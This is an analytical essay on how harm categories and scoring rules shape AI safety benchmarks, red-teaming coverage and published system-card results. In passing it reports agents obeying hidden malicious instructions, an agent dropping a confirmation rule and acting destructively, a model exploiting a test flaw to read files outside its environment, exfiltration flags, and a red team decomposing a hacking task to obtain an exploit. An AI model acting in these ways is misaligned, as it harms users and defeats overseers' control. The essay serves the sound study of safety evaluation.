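The memory gap is an example of missing variety. In most memory benchmarks, an attacker plants something harmful in the agent's memory. But an agent that runs out of space may also summarise its history and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", with no attacker involved. Seven memory benchmarks would not have caught this failure. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after it happened.

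Counting the categories a benchmark covers also doesn't show whether it measures how useful the agent is. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score on them.

The ten categories are a scheme too, and a different scheme would show different gaps. Robustness appears empty only because it has its own category. If the researchers had treated inconsistent behaviour as a form of tool misuse, the gap would have been hidden in a category with five benchmarks. One of the nine multi-agent benchmarks covers financial fraud by groups of colluding agents, so a reader looking for fraud under "direct misuse" could miss it. The first author assigned the categories alone. Three language models then looked for mistakes, but, as the researchers acknowledge, checking existing labels provides weaker evidence than labelling independently.

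### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues also tested whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no evidence that the benchmarks agreed.

Part of this is expected, because the benchmarks measure different things. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. InjecAgent also barely distinguished between the models, because 10 of the 12 tied with no failures.

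The result also depends heavily on the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 100% of cases. Grok 4.20, the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, did best, failing in 40%. The researchers attribute this to very capable agents following every instruction, including planted ones. However, they calculated the failure rate as one minus AgentDojo's security score, and the pattern is odd enough that someone should check whether a higher score means a safer agent, as they assumed.

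Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19, which is still no evidence of agreement. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W to about 0.56, which would be unlikely to occur by chance. The researchers found similar rankings across most of AgentDojo's test settings, but reversed scores would also give similar rankings across those settings.

Comparing two benchmarks within a single category gives a firmer result. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test hidden malicious instructions. Qwen 3.5 Plus failed in 50% of AgentDojo cases, a figure that is the same whether the score counts failures or passes, and in none of 50 InjecAgent cases. By the 3/*n* rule, zero out of 50 puts the failure rate below about 6%, but only for cases like those 50, which were the first 25 of each of two types and not a random sample. Someone who used only InjecAgent could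 report that they had covered hidden instructions and found no problem.

### Filling gaps on purpose

A team that knows which categories are thinly covered can write attacks for them. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *StepSafe* to train a monitor that decides before each of an AI agent's actions whether to let the agent continue, ask a question or stop it. Their scheme describes each violation on four facets: the safety rule the agent broke, the agent's mistake, the resulting harm and the source of the pressure to misbehave.

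Existing training data had few or no examples of some values. The researchers therefore had language models write 512 new cases, each with a harmless twin that differs in one detail, such as who receives a file. Gaps in the scheme prompted 184 of these cases, and the monitor's own errors prompted the other 328. The new data changed the mix of unsafe examples considerably:

| Value | Growth in its share of unsafe examples |
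|---|---|
| Mistake: misreporting what happened | 7.9 times |
| Mistake: wrong record of the current state | 3.6 times |
| Broken rule: responding safely to an incident | 3.2 times |
| Source: the agent's stored memory | 2.7 times |
| Source: another agent | 1.6 times |
| Harm: environmental damage | Still almost no examples |
| Source: a faulty policy | Still almost no examples |

These figures describe training data, not a test of a finished system. Growth factors can also make a small change look large. A share that grows 7.9 times might have gone from 0.5% to 4%. And because shares must add up to 100%, the share of violations that came from a user's request fell as other shares grew, even though nobody removed any of those violations.

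Filling the gaps apparently helped. With the new cases added, the monitor missed fewer violations and interrupted harmless work less often on test sets that contained none of those cases. This is better evidence than a fuller table because it shows that the added examples improved the monitor's performance on other cases.

The method is limited as a way of finding failures, though, because it can only fill gaps that the scheme makes visible. The four facets have 12, 10, 10 and 8 values, or 9,600 combinations, so 512 cases leave most of them empty even if every value has some examples. Versions of one model, GPT-5.6, wrote the cases, turned them into full transcripts and reviewed them, so the cases may be less varied than their labels.

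### When developers know the categories in advance

Testing can also look thorough because developers have prepared for it. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work. They found that defenders who see a harm taxonomy before the test often strengthen the system against the risks on it, which makes attacks based on those categories less effective.

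A chatbot that developers have hardened against fraud is presumably safer, but they may have fixed only the forms of fraud they expected. If a filter blocks any message that mentions a bank and an account number, a hundred fraud prompts about banks will produce no failures, while a fake message from a hospital gets through. The fraud category then has tests and a low measured failure rate, but that rate mostly reflects what the filter blocks.

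The evidence for this finding is limited. Ren and colleagues support it by quoting an outside expert whose manager told the team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. That advice concerns methods of attack, not categories of harm, though the same thing plausibly happens with both. The researchers also suggest that taxonomies can help red teams find blind spots, so they aren't arguing for testing without one.

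If testers follow the manager's advice and skip every known attack on the assumption that somebody has fixed it, nobody checks whether the fix worked or whether a later update broke it.

Other interviewees worked from lists so specific that coverage meant checking off entries. The same expert received four to five thousand sensitive keywords, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided a keyword list between them and discussed only the words on it. A team can truthfully report that it tested every entry on such a list, but the bank message would still pass if it contained none of the words.

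A clean report may also reflect pressure to find nothing. One tester said his boss had hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

A red team can guard against some of this by withholding part of its plan. It might tell developers that it will test for fraud but keep half the forms of fraud secret until they have finished their fixes. If the system then fails on none of 100 disclosed prompts but 12 of 100 withheld ones, the developers have fixed the examples they knew about but not the wider problem.

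### Has anyone compared schemes directly?

The most direct way to find out how a scheme affects coverage would be to have comparable teams attack the same system using different schemes. No published trial appears to have done this with human red teams.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, researchers rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises to name a harm at three levels of detail from a single taxonomy. For physical harm, the broad version said "physical harm", the middle one said "loss of life harm", and the narrow one also named step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. The same AI attacker then used each version against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

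| Type of harm | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The overall differences in attack success rate are small but statistically significant. They arise partly because naming a notorious harm can trigger refusals. On GLM-5.2, the attack success rate for physical harm was 13.9% with the broad wording and about 5% with either of the more specific wordings. A team that tested only ricin might overestimate how well this model was protected against physical harm, because its protection was mainly against requests that sounded deadly.

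The researchers conclude that coverage is "a design decision" more than a discovery, and that finding few harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. Their results support the second point well but are weaker evidence about coverage, because a success rate doesn't show how many different kinds of failure the attackers found. A broad instruction could produce more successes that are all alike. The experiment also varied the level of detail within one taxonomy, so it can't show whether attackers find more with a tree than with a faceted scheme, or with overlapping categories than with exclusive ones.

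Answering those questions would take a trial with several teams for each scheme, since two teams can differ for reasons unrelated to their lists. Outside reviewers would have to sort the failures, as in the comparison of listed and free testing suggested earlier. Otherwise each team would count with its own scheme, and the team with the longest list would probably appear to have found the most.

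## How category choices change reported results

A team that tests a model on 15 harm categories often wants to report one overall score so that readers can compare the model with others. To calculate it, the team has to decide how much each category counts.

### Four ways to get one number

A team can report the share of all prompts on which the model failed. It can also average the failure rates of the categories, so that each category counts equally regardless of how many prompts it has. It can report only the category with the highest failure rate, or weight failures by severity, so that helping someone build a bomb counts for more than telling a rude joke.

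Pooling and averaging use the same formula:

headline rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is the failure rate in one category, and each w is that category's weight. The weights add up to 1. In a pooled rate, a category's weight is its share of the prompts. In an average of k categories, every weight is 1/k.

Suppose model A fails 10% of the time in category 1 and 2% in category 2, while model B fails 4% and 6% of the time:

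| Rule | Model A | Model B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two categories | 6% | 5% | A |
| Average after splitting category 2 into three | 4% | 5.5% | B |
| Pooled, 80% of prompts in category 1 | 8.4% | 4.4% | A |
| Pooled, 20% of prompts in category 1 | 3.6% | 5.6% | B |
| Worst category | 10% | 6% | A |

In the second row, each model fails at the same rate in the three new categories as it did in the old one. A's average is (10 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 4%, and B's is (4 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 5.5%, so the ranking reverses even though neither model's responses changed.

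The first four rows differ only in the weight of category 1. If that weight is w, A's rate minus B's is 6w − 4(1 − w) = 10w − 4 percentage points. A looks worse than B when category 1 has more than 40% of the weight, and better when it has less.

If one model does at least as well as another in every category, no set of weights can reverse their ranking. But this holds only for the categories the team used. A model that fails less often on fraud tests overall may fail more often on romance scams, and a team that split fraud into narrower categories could give romance scams enough weight to reverse the ranking.

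Reporting the worst category's failure rate avoids the need for weights, but the same model tends to look worse when the team divides its list into more categories. If a category with a 6% failure rate consists of three equal parts with rates of 1%, 2% and 15%, splitting it raises the worst rate to 15%. Chance also tends to raise the worst rate as the number of categories grows. If a model's true failure rate is 5% in each of 15 categories and the team runs 100 prompts in each, there is about a 62% chance that at least one category will show a rate of 9% or more.

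### A reversal in OpenAI's scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for two ChatGPT models released that August, gives a separate score for each of eight categories. Each score is the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. The table has no overall score, but the eight scores average 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 90% for the older GPT-5.3 Instant. The older model does better when the two are compared by their worst category, which is gore for both. GPT-5.3 Instant scores 81.2% on gore and Sol scores 76.5%.

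Sol also scores lower on extremism and hate. If OpenAI had split gore, extremism and hate into three categories each, and each new category had kept the original score, the older model would have averaged 90.8% and Sol 90.6%.

Some of these gaps may reflect different results on only a few prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts with the scores, but the scores of all six models in the table match whole numbers of failures out of 53 prompts for extremism and 57 for hate, or out of multiples of those numbers. If the tests used 53 and 57 prompts, Sol failed five extremism prompts and one hate prompt, while the older model failed three extremism prompts and no hate prompts.

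The bank message would probably fall under "nonviolent illicit behavior", a category whose scores are consistent with about 300 prompts. If so, one failure on hate would count about five times as much in an unweighted average across categories as one failure on nonviolent illicit behavior.

Neither average estimates how often users receive harmful responses, because OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also piloted a check on conversations broadly representative of recent use, with identifying details removed. Such a sample weights each harm by how often it comes up. It works for common harms such as fraud, but requests for nerve agents are so rare that they would hardly affect the total.

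### Weighting by severity

A count that treats all failures alike can hide the worst ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, worked through 50,319 internal coding tasks. OpenAI labelled misaligned behaviour, such as deception or ignoring instructions, by severity. About 7,400 tasks (14.8%) had flags at severity 1 or 2, while only 42 flags reached severity 3. Doubling the number of severity 3 flags would have raised a combined total by less than 1%.

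OpenAI avoids this problem by reporting milder and severe flags separately. Both were lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had milder flags on 19.7% of tasks and 66 severe flags. But among the milder flags, those for exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) increased, which the totals alone would not show.

Separate rates can also show that a model's resistance varies with the severity of the harm. In a test built from attacks designed to defeat earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 22% of requests for moderately harmful help with violence and 48% of requests for severely harmful help. A combined rate for violence would have been about 35% if the two sets were the same size.

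Other researchers combine severity with the failure rate. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, tested nine models on prompts about financial misconduct. Three judge models labelled each response as a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with some harmless general information) or a harmful disclosure. They also rated the severity of each disclosure and noted any legal or ethical disclaimer. When all three judges agree, the scores work like this:

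| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Safe alternative | +0.5 |
| Plain refusal | 0 |
| Harmful, low severity | −0.17 |
| Harmful, medium severity | −0.33 |
| Harmful, high severity | −0.5 |

A disclaimer reduces the penalty for a harmful response by a fifth. When the judges disagree, each label counts in proportion to the number of judges who chose it, and the researchers subtract up to 0.1 for the disagreement. A model's final score is the average over all its responses.

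This score puts two models in the opposite order from their failure rates. With randomness in the models' output turned off, Qwen3-8B failed on 86.7% of prompts and Qwen3-32B on 88.5%, but the smaller model had the worse score, −0.324 against −0.309. The averages don't show why. The smaller model may have made more severe disclosures, offered fewer safe alternatives, added fewer disclaimers and/or divided the judges more often.

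The weights are also a matter of judgement. Suppose that in 100 attempts each, one chatbot writes 30 clumsy, low-severity scam messages and another writes nine polished, high-severity ones. If a low-severity failure counts a third as much as a high-severity one, as it does in this scoring system, the first chatbot looks slightly worse (10 points against 9). If it counts a tenth as much, the second looks three times as bad (9 points against 3). A team that uses weights should publish the number of failures at each severity level so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

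### What recent system cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, pools results from 16 policy areas and seven languages into a single rate of harmless responses to harmful requests. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the rate was 94.67% for the new model and 96.34% for Claude Opus 5.

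Most of the 1.67-point gap between the new model and Opus 5 came from one of the 16 areas, illegal substances. If each area had the same number of prompts, the new model must have done at least 13 percentage points worse than Opus 5 in that area, because a sixteenth of the prompts produced more than half of the gap. Anthropic explains the drop in words, but the pooled rate alone would make it look like a slight decline in every area.

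The definition of harm also contributed to the gap. In one case, the model refused to name a dose for injection, then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such responses as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. A public health service might well count some of them as successes. On claude.ai, where the model has a system prompt with safety instructions, the ranking reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 99.53% and Opus 5 at 98.54%.

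Anthropic reports results for longer conversations separately for each area. It warns readers not to compare the areas, because each has its own grading criteria. Readers therefore can't use these scores to identify the model's weakest area, and an average of them would be hard to interpret.

The two companies' main tests of harmful requests differ in several ways:

| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
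|---|---|---|
| Result | One rate for 16 policy areas | Eight separate rates |
| Counts as a failure | Helping with the requested harm | Output that company policy disallows |
| Prompts | Harmful requests in seven languages | Difficult cases based on real use |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error for the pooled rate | Notes on which changes are statistically significant |

Neither company reports the number of prompts per category or how often its graders agree with people alongside these results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gives more detail on attacks designed to get around a model's refusals, with a 95% confidence interval for each category. The widths of these intervals imply roughly 400 attacks per category.

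Tests also change between cards. Anthropic replaced its test for influence operations, such as networks of fake citizens, with a broader one of 16 scenarios, each run in ten conversations. Partial help now counts as harmful. A lower score than in an earlier card could therefore come from the new test rather than from a change in the model. OpenAI similarly advises against comparing its scores with those in older cards.

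Category rates leave out some of the most interesting findings. Trajectory Labs, an outside red team, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with hacking. In ten sessions, the testers divided a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as writing a fix or explaining a type of vulnerability, and never told the model the overall goal. In four of these sessions, they got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the missing steps.

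A judge that scores each request separately would record no failures in those sessions. The harm comes from the combination of requests, so a scheme can count it only if it has a category for whole projects. Anthropic describes the sessions in prose instead. Elsewhere in the card, it reports that another partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Someone who read only the tables of harmful requests would miss both findings.

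### How official lists shape reports

Governments and regulators have their own lists of risks. NIST's AI 600-1 framework, which testers reportedly found too vague in places, lists 12 risks of generative AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks.

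A developer may report on a subject because it is on an official list, even without a good way to measure it. Anthropic follows a compliance framework written partly for the EU code, and its card for Mythos 5.1 compares the model with a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A version of the model without safety training scored in the range associated with that threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to reveal differences between strong models and used simulated people as targets.

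The EU's requirement to look for other risks will achieve little unless companies have a way to find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

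Most companies scored close to zero on committing to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and did not describe a process for detecting new threats. Under these written frameworks, a red team that found a new kind of catastrophic risk would usually have no set way to get it added to the categories.

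Unlike the overall percentages, the low scores on this criterion don't depend on how the researchers weighted the 65 criteria. But Stelling and colleagues judged companies' written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Some companies may also have revised their frameworks since December 2025.

Unexpected findings change what companies report. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. That finding fitted an existing category, but OpenAI went further in August 2026 and added a set of tests for users under 18, with categories including eating disorders, emotional reliance and age-restricted goods.

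The law may discourage companies from writing such additions into their frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. A company that adds a risk to its framework also adds a commitment that it could break. I don't know of evidence that this has stopped any company from adding a risk, but a law that rewarded companies for reporting new risks would at least encourage additions.

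### Common and local schemes

If every developer used the same categories, readers could compare models more easily. MLCommons, the industry consortium whose hazard list several of the schemes above borrow, set out to provide a shared standard for comparing models and tracking their safety over time. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defined 13 hazard categories and included tests for seven of them, with 43,090 prompts built from templates.

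That version was a trial, and MLCommons said nobody should use it to judge a model's safety. It covered one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. Its imagined users included malicious and vulnerable people, so it partly covered the pensioner who receives the bank message. But a children's service or a bank would need tests for situations it left out.

Dimino and colleagues built a harm taxonomy for finance, with 989 prompts in 34 narrow categories such as sanctions evasion, account takeover and exploitation of vulnerable people. They argue that models refuse openly harmful requests but often help with financial misconduct that sounds professional, such as market manipulation presented as research. If so, testing a model against a general list of harms could make it look safe enough for a bank when it isn't.

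Their results are consistent with this argument but don't establish it. The models failed on 53% to 92% of the prompts with randomness turned off. But the system prompt told them to act as a former "black-hat trader" who explains financial crimes "without moral judgment", which would probably raise the failure rate on any subject. The researchers don't report how the same models did on a general benchmark under the same conditions, so the size of the gap is unknown.

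A local scheme can also have the wrong weights for a particular user. Each narrow category in the finance benchmark has 28 to 31 prompts. Cryptocurrency has four of these categories and lending discrimination has two, so cryptocurrency counts about twice as much in the pooled rate (117 prompts against 59). A mortgage lender would probably want lending discrimination to count more than cryptocurrency.

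Shared category names do less for comparability than one might hope. OpenAI's August card has four different self-harm scores for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Self-harm score |
|---|---|
| Difficult conversations | 93.4% |
| Difficult conversations, standards for under-18s | 98.7% |
| Prompts with images | 92.3% |
| Long conversations with a simulated user | 90.1% |

The first score covers only the final response, whereas the last is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. When one company's scores for the same harm and model differ by more than eight points, a two-point gap between companies is weak evidence that their models differ. A useful comparison needs the same prompts and judge as well as the same category.

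Results also depend on who chose the prompts. A test built from OpenAI's past failures is likely to be hard for OpenAI's models. Another company's model might do better on it simply because it has different weaknesses.

The two kinds of scheme can work together. Developers could all run a small common set of prompts that outsiders choose and score, and each could add tests for the way people will use its product. A buyer could use the common results to help choose between models, and the added tests to help decide whether the chosen model is safe enough for a bank or a school.

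### Results that readers can regroup

Publishing the number of prompts and failures in each category would take little effort and would let readers pool the results, average them or apply their own weights. A mortgage lender using the finance benchmark, for example, could leave out cryptocurrency and give lending discrimination more weight.

To split categories or sort cases into a different scheme, readers need a label for each case. A red team could publish a table with one row per test, giving the scenario, the local categories that apply, any matching common categories, the severity and the judge's verdict. A bank could then count fraud by type of scam, and a regulator could group the same rows by the risks in the EU code. The scenario belongs in the table because ten conversations from one scenario are not ten independent tests. Readers can regroup the rows only by recorded features,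 such as the intended victim's age.

Publishing the text of each test has risks. Vidgen and colleagues released their prompts but not the models' responses, some of which could have helped people cause harm. They also warned that published prompts can end up in training data, so that a model scores well without becoming safer. For later versions, they considered withholding a random subset of the prompts or delaying publication, for example by six months. A red team could publish the labels and keep the text private, but readers couldn't check the labels. An outside reviewer could read a random sample and report how often they agreed with the team's labels.

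Case-level labels also make it easier for a company to search for a flattering headline score. In the example at the start of this section, the maker of model A would prefer to average four categories, and the maker of model B would prefer two. Each company should choose how to calculate its headline score before it sees the results, and publish that score even if another grouping would look better.
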